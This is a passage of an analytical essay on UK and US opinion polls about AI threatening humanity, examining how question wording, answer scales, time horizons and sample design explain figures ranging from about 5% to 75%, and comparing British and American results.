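In December 2025, 75% of UK adults told YouGov they were concerned that AI could eventually pose a threat to humanity, with 29% very concerned and 45% somewhat concerned (the total differs because of rounding). Another 20% were not very or not at all concerned, and the remaining 5% or so presumably didn't know.

The figures in YouGov's article come from two online surveys, one of 1,287 adults on 4 December about AI in general and one of 1,187 adults on 8 December about AI that takes actions. The question about humanity could have been in either survey, but the margin of error on the 75% is about 2.5 points in both cases.

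### "Could", "eventually" and "threat"

Each of these words makes it easier to say yes. Anyone who thinks the chance is above zero should accept that AI *could* become a threat. "Eventually" sets no deadline, so it covers dangers that a respondent expects in 500 years. Something can also be a threat to humanity without ending it, as nuclear weapons have been for decades.

Respondents who call AI a threat to humanity may be thinking of harms other than mass death. For a separate project, YouGov had an AI system interview more than 1,200 UK adults about AI. One man from the North West, aged 55 or over, complained that social media and news were being manipulated and concluded, "It will all end in chaos." He could reasonably say he was concerned about a threat to humanity while thinking only of propaganda.

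The headline figure also depends heavily on the answer "somewhat", which three in five of the people counted as concerned chose. Some of them probably worry about AI a good deal, but others may have picked a moderate answer on a subject they rarely think about. "Somewhat" is also only slightly different from the next option down, "not very concerned". If a third of the "somewhat" group had chosen "not very" instead, the headline figure would have been 60%, though hardly anyone's view of AI would have been different.

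Pollsters can also change the total by relabelling the scale. In Stone's survey that month, 53% chose one of the top two answers, "extremely" or "very" concerned, about AI taking control of nuclear weapons. That is well below YouGov's 75%, although similar shares chose the top answer (32% in Stone's survey and 29% in YouGov's). The 29% is probably a better starting point than the 75% for estimating how many Britons were seriously worried in December 2025, but it too includes people worried about something other than extinction.

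### Trusting AI to act

Many Britons also appear to want AI kept under close supervision. When YouGov showed people a list of tasks, 72% said they would never trust AI to act on their behalf without their approving each action first. Smaller majorities would never trust it with political decisions (66%), financial decisions (64%), sensitive personal data (63%) or a vehicle without human oversight (62%). Only 8% said they would trust it with every task.

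The 72% is not clear evidence that people fear losing control of AI. An AI that acts without approval is a step closer to one that people can't stop, but people also have more ordinary reasons to want the final say, such as not wanting a chatbot to book the wrong flight. Even for travel decisions, which pose no danger to humanity, 42% would never trust AI.

Distrust of AI and concern that it threatens humanity overlap only partly. YouGov found that 60% of adults had little or no trust in AI to make decisions or take actions. Even if all of them were concerned about a threat to humanity, another 15% of adults must have been concerned without expressing that distrust. The share who did trust AI to act is less certain, because YouGov's article gives 18% in its summary but 14% in its main text (1% trusted it a lot and 13% somewhat). The 14% figure is probably right because it comes with a breakdown.

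Most people who used AI were concerned too. YouGov found that 34% of adults had used it frequently in the previous 12 months and 25% occasionally, a total of 59%. Since 75% of all adults were concerned, at least 57% of users must have been, even if every non-user was. Ipsos had found earlier that year, however, that non-users were much more likely than users to see AI as a risk to society.

### One question, one day

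YouGov asks each of its "daily questions" on a single day and publishes it separately. The subjects vary widely. On 17 December, for example, YouGov (2025) asked 7,352 adults in Great Britain whether life would be better or worse if humanity became a single connected mind, as in some science fiction. Several of the questions in 2026 were about AI. On 19 February YouGov (2026) asked 4,668 adults which of several views about the development of AI came closest to their own.

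These samples are large enough that the margin of error for a result near 50% is only about 1.1 points with 7,352 people and 1.4 points with 4,668. A longer political survey that February reached 1,744 adults over three days, for a margin of 2.3 points (YouGov, 2026). The different sample sizes of the two daily polls suggest that YouGov takes as many answers as it gets in a day instead of aiming for a fixed number.

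But a large sample doesn't make a daily question more representative. Anyone who is busy that day misses it, whereas a survey that runs from Saturday to Monday reaches some people who are free only at the weekend and some who are free only during the week. If panel members can see the subject before they decide whether to take part, those with strong opinions about it may also be more likely to answer, and weighting by age or region would not correct for that.

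A single question also makes it difficult to tell who is paying attention. In a longer survey, pollsters can look for people who contradict themselves or give impossible answers, like the respondents who told Public First that incomes would fall by more than 100%. They can also ask people to explain their answers, as Public First did with those who thought extinction very unlikely.

On the other hand, a daily question should come closer to capturing someone's first reaction, because respondents haven't just spent several minutes thinking about the same subject. YouGov asked its list question on extinction after other questions about the end of humanity, and in December 2025 some respondents may have been asked about distrust of AI before threats. The numbering of YouGov's results pages suggests that it asks up to three daily questions, though, so one could still influence the next.

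How far YouGov's daily questions can be compared with its longer surveys depends mainly on the wording. Its daily questions on AI were worded differently from its December 2025 question, so a difference between the results would not show that opinion had changed. If the wording had been identical, the difference in method could easily explain a three-point gap, but a ten-point gap would be hard to explain by method alone.

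### Extinction in the news

On 10 September 2026 YouGov asked directly whether "the possibility of artificial intelligence (AI) ending all human life" was "a realistic or unrealistic prospect" (*Do you think the possibility of artificial intelligence (AI) ending all human*, 2026). The press does not seem to have reported the result, which leaves only the wording and timing to assess.

Two days earlier, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, had publicly resigned and accused the companies of gambling with people's lives. *Will AI really lead to human extinction?* (Kohout, 2026) quotes him as saying "there is a strong chance we could all die in the immediate future". On 9 September Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), replied in support. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more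 than 10% and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. This chronology comes from a SmarterArticles blog post, *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026), which adds that the BBC and the Guardian covered the warnings.

YouGov very probably chose its question because of this news, since the wording is close to Hubinger's claim that AI "could kill all humans". Respondents who had followed the story knew that someone who works on the problem for a living considered extinction a serious possibility, while those who had missed it may have found the question bizarre.

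Much of the coverage came too late to affect the answers. On 12 September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay calling for slower progress, and Coxon gave the BBC an interview. By 15 September, another departing researcher, this one from Google DeepMind, had warned that AI might kill everyone, and Siegler (2026) wrote in *AI's "No Fate" Future* that the fear was "going mainstream". Around this time, a group of MPs and peers sent the prime minister a letter, organised by ControlAI, asking for a ban on superintelligence. Robbins (2026), in *The AI Apocalypse is Extremely Boring Now*, describes the letter as recent on 20 September, so it may have come before or after YouGov's question.

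YouGov's 2023 list survey also began just after a warning of extinction made headlines, but the 2026 warnings were more specific. The Center for AI Safety's statement gave no probability, whereas Hubinger gave both a probability and a ten-year timeframe.

YouGov could test fairly cheaply whether the September answers reflected lasting beliefs by repeating the question in a quiet month. With 5,000 respondents each time, the margin of error for the change would be about two points. A fall of five points or more would suggest that some of the September answers were a reaction to that week's news. If the result stayed the same, either the warnings had made little difference or their effect had lasted, and YouGov would need a measurement from before 8 September to tell which.

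### "Realistic" and "likely"

The September question is much more precise about the outcome than the December one, because "ending all human life" excludes propaganda, unemployment and disasters with survivors. The wording is also balanced. It includes both "realistic" and "unrealistic", so people who tend to agree with whatever a pollster suggests have no obvious statement to agree with. But the question has no timeframe, and "realistic" is hard to translate into a probability.

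In everyday speech, an outcome can be realistic, meaning worth taking seriously, even if it is quite improbable. Many homeowners would call a serious fire a realistic prospect and insure against it, while being fairly sure that their house will never burn down. Someone who, like Hubinger, put the chance of extinction at slightly over 10% could, without contradicting themselves, call it realistic in YouGov's poll and unlikely in Ipsos's.

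In official British usage, "realistic" implies a much higher probability. Government intelligence analysts reserve the phrase "realistic possibility" for a chance of roughly 40% to 50%. Prosecutors bring charges only if there is a "realistic prospect of conviction", meaning that conviction is more likely than not. Few respondents will have had these definitions in mind, but a police officer or lawyer might well apply a stricter standard than most people.

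Some respondents may also have answered "realistic" because they thought AI could end human life in the real world and not only in films, without considering how probable it was. Others may have taken the question to be about Coxon and Hubinger, and answered "realistic" to say that the two were not cranks. The wording encourages this a little, because the question was whether a *possibility* is realistic, and people can think something is a real possibility but very unlikely.

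The invented respondents below show how the same belief could lead to different answers in three polls.

| Belief | Concerned about an eventual threat (YouGov, 2025) | Extinction realistic (YouGov, 2026) | Extinction likely (Ipsos, 2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 60% chance that AI kills everyone this century | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A 10% chance that AI kills everyone this century | Yes | Probably | No |
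| A 0.1% chance, which is still frightening | Yes | Probably not | No |
| No chance of extinction, but AI could help terrorists kill millions | Yes | No | No |
| AI will replace humans in 1,000 years, which is nothing to worry about | No | Yes | Yes |

Anyone who thinks extinction is likely ought to think it realistic, so if the same people are asked both questions at the same time, at least as many should call it realistic as call it likely. The last row shows that this rule doesn't hold for concern. People who fit that row are probably rare, and more Britons would probably say they are concerned about a vague threat than call the end of all human life realistic.

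YouGov does ask about likelihood in other daily questions. *If an asteroid the same size as the one that wiped out* (2026), from 26 November, describes an asteroid due to hit Earth in a year and asks "how likely or unlikely" it is that humanity could prevent the impact. A question on AI that was as specific about the danger and the deadline might ask how likely it is that AI will end all human life by 2050, and the answers would be easier to compare with those that Ipsos collected in 2023.

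In the United States, YouGov instead asked people how concerned they were about AI causing the end of humanity. In September 2026, 61% of liberals and 44% of conservatives were concerned, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*.

### Worried, and still using it

YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* appeared in mid-September, prompted by that week's warnings. The "impact" of AI includes its effects on jobs, schools and elections, so growing worry about it doesn't mean that more people expected extinction. The warnings also can't have caused any increase before 8 September.

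AI companies were also unpopular. In early October, Hale (2026) reported in *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies* that three in five Britons were not fans of the AI giants. Such distrust could make people more worried about extinction, if they fear what reckless companies might build, or less worried, if they dismiss the warnings as advertising.

By late October, about seven weeks after Coxon's resignation, YouGov's *Britons are concerned about AI* singled out privacy and trust as the main concerns and reported that half of Britons used AI every week. The emphasis was similar in the AI-led interviews, where 32% of participants brought up misuse and online harms, including fraud, scams and deepfakes, and 26% brought up ethics, fairness and social impact. Those participants were not nationally representative, and people willing to be interviewed by an AI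 are probably more comfortable with it than most. Still, the worries Britons bring up seem to be mostly about harms that they or their families might experience soon.

Even someone terrified of extinction from AI has little reason to give up chatbots, because one person quitting makes almost no difference to whether AI ends humanity. This helps explain why people can read a warning of extinction and open a chatbot within the hour, which SmarterArticles finds puzzling. People who stop typing personal details into a chatbot, however, do protect their privacy. Weekly use is therefore better evidence that people's worries about privacy are mild than that their worries about extinction are.

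Protests are a slightly better test, because they aim to change what companies and governments do. On 28 February 2026, about 300 people marched past AI companies' offices in King's Cross, London, in what the campaign group PauseAI called the largest protest ever held specifically about AI safety. The UK has roughly 55 million adults, so if 29% were very concerned about a threat to humanity, there was one marcher for about every 50,000 of them. The small turnout suggests that almost none of the 29% treated AI as a cause to organise around, although most people never march about anything and many who were concerned won't have heard of the event.

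Robbins goes further, arguing that apocalyptic fear of AI belongs mainly to an elite. Robbins says that surveys that prime people to think about the dangers of AI "tend to provoke a response", whereas the subject had not featured in the Ipsos Issues Index, which asks Britons what issues face the country without suggesting any. The priming criticism fairly applies to the December 2025 question, which named the danger and asked only how concerned people were. The Issues Index is weaker evidence, because someone who thinks AI might kill everyone in 30 years could still sensibly name the health service or the cost of living as the most important issue facing Britain now. Robbins, who opposes ControlAI's proposed ban, writes that apocalyptic feeling does not seem to be growing among the public, "at least yet".

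## Why the percentages differ and whether belief has risen

Robbins' impression that apocalyptic feeling isn't growing is hard to check, because British pollsters have rarely asked the same question about AI and extinction twice. The table sorts their main results by type of question.

| Type | Date | Pollster | Sample | Outcome | Time horizon | Base | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| List | Sept 2016 | YouGov | 1,581 | AI among the likeliest causes of extinction (up to three choices) | None | All GB adults | 5% |
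| List | Jan 2022 | YouGov | 1,747 | Same | None | All GB adults | 7% |
| List | May–June 2023 | YouGov | 2,076 | Same | None | All GB adults | 17% |
| List | March 2023 | Public First | 2,003 | Real risk that AI causes a breakdown in civilisation | 50 years | All UK adults | 20% |
| List | March 2023 | Public First | 2,003 | AI trying to take over or destroy civilisation, among AI's top three risks | None | All UK adults | 29% |
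| Open-ended | July–Aug 2024 | Rethink Priorities | 1,452 | AI among the three likeliest causes of extinction | 100 years | All GB adults | 9% |
| Likelihood | Jan 2022 | YouGov | 1,747 | Extinction from any cause | Own lifetime | All GB adults | 9% |
| Likelihood | Sept 2023 | Ipsos | 5,098 | AI leads to extinction | None | All UK adults (16+) | 19% |
| Likelihood | Spring 2024 | Public First | Over 2,000 | A superintelligence, if built, seeks to destroy civilisation | None after it is built | All UK adults | 38% |
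| Probability | March 2023 | Public First | 2,003 | At least a 10% chance that advanced AI causes extinction | 100 years | All UK adults | 21% |
| Probability | March 2023 | Public First | 2,003 | Same | 100 years | Those with an opinion | 27% |
| Probability | Spring 2024 | Public First | Over 2,000 | More than a 10% chance that a superintelligence causes extinction | 100 years | All UK adults | 24% |
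| Concern | March 2023 | Public First | 2,003 | Dangers from AI | 50 years | All UK adults | 49% |
| Concern | Dec 2025 | YouGov | 1,187 or 1,287 | AI could pose a threat to humanity | "Eventually" | All UK adults | 75% |
| Concern | Dec 2025 | YouGov for Diffusion | 2,911 | AI takes control of nuclear weapons | None | All UK adults | 53% |
| Support for a ban | Jan 2025 | YouGov for ControlAI | 2,344 | AI that could break out of its environment | None | All UK adults | 75% |

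In these polls, at most 24% of adults said extinction from AI was likely or put its chance at 10% or more. All the results near or above 50% come from questions about concern or a ban.

The percentages depend most on whether people must expect the outcome or only worry about it to count as a yes, and how strongly. The time horizon is probably the next biggest factor. How the poll treats "don't knows", whether it offers a middle option and which panel it uses each seem to move results by several points, far too little to explain the gap between 19% and 75%. The best evidence for this ranking comes from surveys in which one pollster asked the same people in several ways, and most of those surveys are American.

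### The same people, asked in several ways

In April 2023 Rethink Priorities asked 2,444 Americans on Prolific several types of question, then used a statistical model to adjust the results to match the adult population.

| Answer | Share of US adults |
|---|---|
| AI is the most likely of five causes of human extinction | 4% |
| Extinction from AI is at least moderately likely within 10 years | 9% |
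| Extinction from AI is at least moderately likely within 50 years | 22% |
| I worry at least a fair amount in daily life about AI's negative effects | 28% |
| AI is at least moderately likely to become more intelligent than people | 67% |

At least 18% of Americans (22 minus 4) must have thought AI moderately likely to cause extinction within 50 years but named another cause as the most likely, usually nuclear war, which 42% chose. A question that allowed only one choice therefore missed at least four in five of the people who took the AI risk seriously. YouGov's British list, which allows three choices, should miss fewer.

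Rethink Priorities asked about daily worry in response to a YouGov poll from earlier that month, which had asked Americans how "concerned" they were about AI ending the human race. Rethink Priorities thought this wording ambiguous, partly because people who say they are concerned may not feel anxious. YouGov found 46% concerned about extinction, but only 28% told Rethink Priorities that they worried a fair amount or more about any of AI's negative effects. If "concerned" meant "worried from day to day", YouGov's figure should have been the lower of the two, because extinction is only one of those effects.

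Public First's British poll of March 2023 found a similar gap within one sample, in which 49% were worried about AI but only 21% put the chance of extinction at 10% or more.

### How strong an answer counts

Replacing "concerned" with "likely" doesn't always lower the result, though. YouGov asked Americans both questions in a second poll that April, and 44% called extinction from AI at least somewhat likely, almost the same as the share who were at least somewhat concerned about it. For an "act of God", more people thought it likely than were concerned about it (62% against 42%), perhaps because some believers expect one without dreading it.

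The 44% is far above the 19% of Britons who called extinction likely five months later. Americans may have been more pessimistic, but the answer options also differed. YouGov's scale ran down to "impossible", so people who chose "somewhat likely" may have meant little more than "it could happen". Ipsos instead included "neither likely nor unlikely", which people who were unsure could choose.

Counting only the strongest answer changes the results dramatically.

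| Poll | Top two answers | Top answer only |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction from AI is likely (US, April 2023) | 44% | 17% |
| Concerned about extinction from AI (US, April 2023) | 46% | 18% |
| Concerned about an eventual threat to humanity (UK, December 2025) | 75% | 29% |

In all three cases, about 39% of the people counted as saying yes chose the stronger answer. Three cases are too few to prove anything, but the match suggests that how people choose among the answers on a scale depends partly on habit as well as on the subject. Moving the cut-off by one answer lowers the British figure by 46 points, a larger effect than that of any other difference in method measurable from these polls.

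When a poll asks for a numerical estimate, a headline could also fairly use either the median or the most common answer, and the two can differ widely. In Rethink Priorities' 2023 poll of Americans, the median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI was about 15%, but the most common answer was only about 1%.

### Earlier questions and added arguments

YouGov's two American polls of April 2023 come closest to testing whether the other questions in a survey affect the answers. *How concerned, if at all, are you about the possibility that AI* (2023) reports the first poll, in which 19% of 20,810 adults surveyed on 3 April were very concerned and 27% somewhat concerned. Respondents had just answered a question about AI overtaking human intelligence and another that mentioned "profound risks to society and humanity". Critics in the media and online objected that these questions could have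 frightened people into saying they were concerned.

YouGov then surveyed 1,000 adult citizens on 7–11 April with a different questionnaire. It dropped the question about AI's intelligence and put the question with the alarming quotation after the questions on extinction. It asked first about the end of humanity from any cause, then about AI and eight other possible causes. People who called extinction from AI impossible did not get the question about concern. This time, 18% were very concerned and 28% somewhat concerned, again 46% in total.

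This is good evidence that the first questionnaire did not create the concern. It is weaker evidence that context never matters, because YouGov changed several things at once and the effects could have cancelled out. For example, removing the alarming quotation may have lowered concern, while starting with the end of humanity may have raised it. The second poll's margin of error was about three points, so it could also have missed a small effect.

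In the second poll, YouGov also tested three wordings of a question about pausing AI development, and support barely changed between them. Rewording a question about extinction may not have the same effect as adding arguments to a question about policy, and British pollsters don't appear to have published an experiment on the wording of extinction questions.

One of the three wordings was identical to a question in the first poll. Support for a pause was 69% in the first poll, and a few days later it was 61% among the roughly one-third of respondents who saw the same wording. This eight-point drop is about three times the standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The first poll came soon after an open letter calling for a pause, and interest may have faded. If so, a few days of news affected support for a pause more than adding or removing arguments did, while concern about extinction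 did not change.

### Outcome and time horizon

A narrower outcome should get a lower figure, because everyone who expects extinction also expects civilisation to break down. Public First found almost no difference between the two, at 21% and 20%, although its questions also had different formats and time horizons. In America, YouGov found that fewer people were concerned about the human race ending from any cause (43%) than about nuclear weapons (66%) or AI (46%) ending it, although the figure for any cause should logically be at least as high as the other two.

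YouGov attributes this to the conjunction fallacy, the tendency to judge a detailed story more probable than a general event that includes it. The fallacy concerns probability, not worry, but worry may work in a similar way. "The end of the human race" is abstract, and naming a cause helps people imagine it. Any poll that names AI could therefore get a higher figure than one that asks about extinction in general.

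The outcome named in the question seems to matter more when pollsters ask about concern. In the AI Policy Institute's American poll, the share worried about AI acting against human values was 20 points higher than the share worried about extinction. British pollsters have not compared "a threat to humanity" with extinction in the same way, so nobody can say how many of the 75% would have answered differently if YouGov had used the word "extinction".

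The effect of the time horizon is clearer. Rethink Priorities asked the same people about two periods, and 9% thought extinction from AI at least moderately likely within 10 years, compared with 22% within 50. YouGov found a larger difference when it asked Americans about extinction from any cause, which 18% thought at least somewhat likely within 10 years and 51% within 1,000. Ipsos' question had no time limit, so its 19% might fall considerably if the question specified the next 20 years.

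### "Don't know" and the middle option

Excluding people without an opinion raised Public First's figure from 21% to 27%, but it would raise YouGov's only from 75% to 79%, because about 5% of respondents did not give an opinion. Many people are undecided on some questions about AI. King's College London (2026) reported that 24% of 2,000 UK respondents in April 2026 thought AI was positive for humanity, and that between a quarter and a third chose "don't know" on each statement of this kind. If 30% chose "don't know" on the statement about humanity, the share of people with a view who thought AI was positive would be 34%.

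If Ipsos had excluded both the 18% who chose its middle option and those who didn't know, it would have reported that 26% thought extinction likely. If everyone in the middle group had chosen "likely" instead, the figure would have been 37%, still less than half of 75%.

The share of people who choose the middle option also depends on the other options offered. In early 2023 the American pollster Monmouth University found that 46% of respondents expected equal amounts of good and harm from AI and 9% expected more good than harm. When Rethink Priorities asked a similar question about two months later, 19% expected equal amounts and 48% expected more good. Its poll offered more options on either side of the middle, so mild optimists could give a mildly positive answer instead of a neutral one. Monmouth had also described AI as "computers that can think for themselves", which sounds more threatening,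 so the number of options may not explain the whole difference.

### Random and volunteer panels

Ipsos used a random probability panel, while the other pollsters in the table used panels of volunteers. No pollster appears to have tested whether this affects the results by putting the same extinction question to both kinds of panel in Britain at the same time.

Two American results suggest that the difference would be small. When Rethink Priorities reweighted its answers by how often people used the internet, they hardly changed. If anything, people who used it less tended to be more concerned about AI. YouGov found the opposite pattern for AI tools, with 63% of people who used them at least somewhat often concerned about extinction, compared with 37% of those who never did. If a volunteer panel had ten percentage points too many frequent users and ten too few non-users, it would overstate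 concern by 2.6 points (10% of the 26-point gap).

These corrections cover only characteristics that pollsters measure. Volunteers could differ in some other way that matters more, such as how much science fiction they read, but the difference would have to be enormous to turn 19% into 75%.

### The rise on YouGov's list

The clearest British trend is on YouGov's list question, where the share choosing AI as a likely cause of extinction rose from 7% in early 2022 to 17% in mid-2023. To see whether chance could explain this, one calculates the standard error of the difference from the two sample sizes, using the January 2022 survey:

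standard error = √(0.07 × 0.93/1,747 + 0.17 × 0.83/2,076) ≈ 0.0103

The standard error is about one percentage point, so the margin of error is two points and the ten-point rise is nearly ten standard errors. A rise of only two standard errors would be unusual if opinion had not changed. Luck in sampling can't explain the rise, because it is still more than four standard errors even if the true difference before rounding is nine points and weighting doubles the standard error.

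Britons really had become more inclined to name AI as a cause. The margin-of-error formula assumes random samples, so a change in YouGov's panel could also have produced a rise. But if the panel had gained more volunteers who ticked boxes carelessly, other causes would have risen too, and YouGov found that only AI did.

The earlier rise, from 5% in 2016 to 7% in 2022, is less certain. The same calculation gives a margin of error of 1.6 points, and because YouGov rounds its figures, the increase before rounding could have been as small as one point.

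The rise to 17% did not come with an increase in the share who expected extinction in their lifetime.

### Comparisons that don't show a trend

Public First's figures of 21% in 2023 and 24% in 2024 are not directly comparable, because both the question's wording and its threshold changed. If the questions had been the same, the three-point rise would just count as a real change, since the margin of error for the difference is about 2.6 points.

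The uncertainty about Public First's figures is large enough to reverse the trend. Public First may have accidentally left the most pessimistic group out of its British figure for 2023, as it seems to have done in its American report. If so, and if Britons who gave at least 10% split between 1 in 10, 1 in 2 and over 1 in 2 in the same proportions as Americans (12, 7 and 7), the true figure was about 29%. If "greater than 10%" in 2024 also loosely meant "at least 10%", belief fell by about five points.

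Alternatively, the 21% may have been complete, and "greater than" may have excluded people who chose exactly 1 in 10. In that case, only about 11% of Britons would have put the risk above 10% in 2023, and belief would have risen by 13 points. The published figures aren't enough to tell which interpretation is right.

Ipsos' 19% in 2023 and YouGov's 75% in 2025 measure different things, so they don't show a trend. Wording like YouGov's already produced a very high figure in the United States in 2023, when 76% of voters believed AI "could eventually pose a threat to the existence of the human race", according to the Benton Institute's *Poll Shows Overwhelming Concern About Risks From AI*. Britons might well have answered similarly that year if a pollster had asked them.

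### Repeated questions up to 2026

Several repeated British surveys run into 2026 and generally point to growing pessimism about AI. They include the Global Trends results in Ipsos' *Britain's tech anxiety reaches record levels as public scepticism grows* (2026), Ipsos' AI Monitor and YouGov's September 2026 polling on the impact of AI. The Work Foundation's *Public concern over employment and AI is rising* also reports that UK adults increasingly think AI's risks outweigh its benefits.

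None of these surveys tracks belief in extinction. The Work Foundation focuses mainly on jobs, and found that worry about employment rose 13 points in a year to 54%. When ONS (2026) surveyed adults that June, the negative impacts they reported included difficulty telling whether news is fake (81%), use of personal data without consent (77%) and more cybercrime (63%).

People who become more pessimistic about AI in general may not become more afraid of extinction. In Rethink Priorities' survey of Americans, people's worry about AI depended more on whether they expected it to be harmful overall than on whether they expected it to cause extinction. A rise in general worry could therefore come entirely from fears about jobs and fraud.

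YouGov's list question would be the best guide to whether belief has risen since 2023. YouGov repeated it in January 2025, but the coverage focused on nuclear war and did not mention AI. YouGov's September 2026 question about whether AI ending all human life was realistic has no earlier result to compare with.

There is good evidence that more Britons came to see AI as a leading threat to human survival between early 2022 and mid-2023, but no clear evidence of whether that share has changed since. Dreksler and colleagues list the lack of high-quality tracking studies as one of the main gaps in research on attitudes to AI. Ipsos could partly fill this gap by repeating its 2023 question. With another sample of about 5,000, the margin of error for the change would be about 1.5 points, small enough to detect a rise from 19% to 21%.

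### Do people have opinions on this at all?

Some respondents may not have an opinion to measure. Few people have thought carefully about how an AI could kill everyone, and those who answer surveys in return for points have little reason to do so. Rethink Priorities warned that its questions might have produced "pseudo-opinions", answers that people make up on the spot when asked. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that extinction is too remote from everyday life for most people to engage with it.

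Some results support the objection. In YouGov's second American poll, 25% were at least somewhat concerned about an alien invasion ending humanity, and 10% were concerned about all nine causes on the list. On another AI question, many Britons told Public First that people, but not AI companies, should be free to learn from any public text or image. When Public First asked those who gave different answers for humans and AI why, 78% chose "humans and computers are different". Public First concluded that most did not have clearly considered answers.

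The usual reply is that results barely change when pollsters repeat a question. In Britain, YouGov found that 17% and then 18% thought first of humanity's survival when AI came up. In America, 46% were concerned about extinction in both April polls, and 43% were in YouGov's November poll of 1,989 adults. Stability alone is weak evidence, since answers chosen by coin toss would also give stable results. Stability is more convincing if the same polls also show change where one would expect it, as Public First's seem to.

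| UK adults | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Expect human-level AI by the end of the 2030s | 49% | 47% |
| Think human-level AI already exists | 21% | 20% |
| Expect AI to increase unemployment | 64% | 66% |
| Say AI is developing faster than they expected | 38% | 54% |
| Have used ChatGPT multiple times | 19% | 43% |

Public First's respondents noticed that AI was advancing quickly, and many more of them had tried it, but their forecasts hardly changed. People answering at random would not have produced that combination. Answers to YouGov's list question also changed selectively in response to events. When YouGov repeated the question after Russia invaded Ukraine, nuclear war was the only option chosen more often.

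People's answers to different questions are related in ways that make sense, which is the strongest evidence that they reflect real opinions. Rethink Priorities found that Americans who thought extinction within 50 years more likely were also more likely to support a pause in AI research, after allowing for age, education, party and other characteristics. Random answers would not show this connection. A habit of agreeing with everything could create it, but could not easily explain why people who expected AI to do more good than harm were especially likely to oppose a pause. The connection between expecting extinction and wanting regulation was weaker and less certain.

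People also seem to know that expecting AI to cause extinction soon is a minority view. Rethink Priorities asked respondents how many Americans would call extinction from AI within ten years at least moderately likely. The median guess was 13%, not far from the 9% who did. If many people had been hiding their fears to avoid looking foolish, the guesses might have been much higher than 9%. The small gap could reflect some reluctance to admit fear, or the difficulty of guessing what other people think.

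People can sincerely believe that AI is likely to cause human extinction without making it a political priority. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports an American poll of 3,008 registered voters from that May and June, in which 27% thought humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI but only 6% named AI as one of their top two issues. About 2% did both, while 25% held the belief without prioritising AI. Around two-thirds of those who prioritised AI did not hold the belief, so they must have had some other reason, such as jobs. "Don't care" is too harsh a description of the 25%, because they could name only two issues and may have had more immediate worries, such as paying rent. Still, most of them evidently did not treat extinction as a problem for this year's politics.

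## British and American answers compared

Public First and YouGov have each asked Britons and Americans the same questions about AI and catastrophe at about the same time. The answers were close, differing by at most ten points on any question about extinction, civilisation or humanity. Where they differed, Americans were usually more worried. The gap looks much wider in headlines, mainly because American pollsters have often asked questions that nobody asked in Britain.

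### Public First's polls of March 2023

Public First interviewed 2,052 American adults online from 8 to 19 March 2023, starting on the same day as its British poll.

| Public First, March 2023 | UK | US |
|---|---|---|
| At least a 10% chance that AI causes extinction (all adults) | 21% | 19% |
| Same (those with an opinion) | 27% | 26% |
| AI trying to take over or destroy civilisation is an important risk | 29% | 30% |
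| Real risk that AI causes a breakdown in civilisation | 20% | 28% |
| Worried about AI | 49% | 56% |
| Worried about nuclear war | 79% | 77% |
| Worried about climate change | 77% | 66% |

The two-point difference on extinction is within the margin of error, about 2.5 points for a comparison between samples of this size. The differences of seven points on worry about AI and eight points on a breakdown in civilisation are too large to be due to chance. On the published figures, Americans were more worried than Britons but no more likely to put the chance of extinction at 10% or higher.

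Fear of unemployment doesn't seem to explain Americans' extra worry, since 53% of them expected AI to increase unemployment, compared with 64% of Britons. Experience of the technology doesn't seem to explain it either, because about a third of adults in each country had used ChatGPT. However, the American poll continued for five days after OpenAI released GPT-4, while the British one closed that day, so some Americans had seen more alarming news.

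The American report's summary describes 19% as "just over a quarter", which is wrong. The phrase fits the figure of 26% among people with an opinion, and Public First uses it correctly in the main text. The summary also puts the share of Americans who thought human-level AI already existed at 28%, while the main text gives 21%. The British figure was also 21%, so Public First may have adapted one report from the other and missed a number.

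A bigger problem is that the 19% appears to leave out the most pessimistic Americans, who would raise it to 26%. If the British figure leaves out the same group, both published figures are too low and the countries may still have been about level. If the British 21% is complete, Americans were five points more likely to see a serious risk of extinction, which would fit their greater worry. The British tables would show which is true. Until someone checks them, it is safer to say that Britons and Americans gave broadly similar probabilities than that Britons gave slightly higher ones.

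In 2024 Public First polled both countries again. Trying to create a superintelligence was a good idea according to 23% of Americans and 21% of Britons, while 44% of Americans and 40% of Britons had not known that leading AI companies were trying to create one.

The countries differed more on what to do about AI. Public First asked people to choose between staying at the technological frontier and developing AI responsibly, even if that let countries like China take the lead. Americans preferred the frontier by 43% to 35%. Britons preferred responsible development by 43% to 39%, according to the Center for Data Innovation (2024). Americans could prefer the frontier without being less afraid of AI, because someone who thinks AI is dangerous may want their own country to build it first. That argument is more persuasive in a country that is already ahead.

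### YouGov's survey of December 2025

When YouGov asked about whether AI could pose a threat to humanity, 77% of Americans and 75% of Britons said they were concerned. But 39% of Americans were very concerned, compared with 29% of Britons. Strong concern was therefore about a third more common in America, even though the totals were almost the same.

In the earlier polls that separated "very" from "somewhat", about 39% of the people counted as saying yes chose "very". The share was similar among Britons in December 2025, but about half of concerned Americans said "very".

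On some questions in the same survey, Americans were less negative about AI than Britons. Among Americans, 68% said they would never let AI act on their behalf without reviewing each action, compared with 72% of Britons. A smaller share of Americans also distrusted AI systems that make decisions or take actions (53% against 60%). About a third of adults in each country used AI regularly.

YouGov's American and British articles both report samples of 1,287 adults on 4 December and 1,187 on 8 December, which is suspicious. The same dates would be normal for an international project, but the same sample sizes are much less likely, since neither is a round number that YouGov might have set as a target. If each British sample were equally likely to be any of 100 sizes, the chance of both matching the American ones would be 1 in 10,000.

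The British and American articles share several sentences almost word for word, so someone probably wrote one over the other and forgot to change some of the numbers. YouGov's British summary gives 18% for trust in AI to act, while the main text gives 14%. The same mistake would explain this difference, since 18% is the American figure.

The British sample sizes are worth checking against YouGov's tables before relying on them. The results on concern look sound, because the British article gives its own figures for each answer. The difference between the British and American shares who were very concerned also doesn't depend on the exact sample size. Even with only 500 Britons, its margin of error would be about five points, half the gap that YouGov found.

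### The list of likely causes

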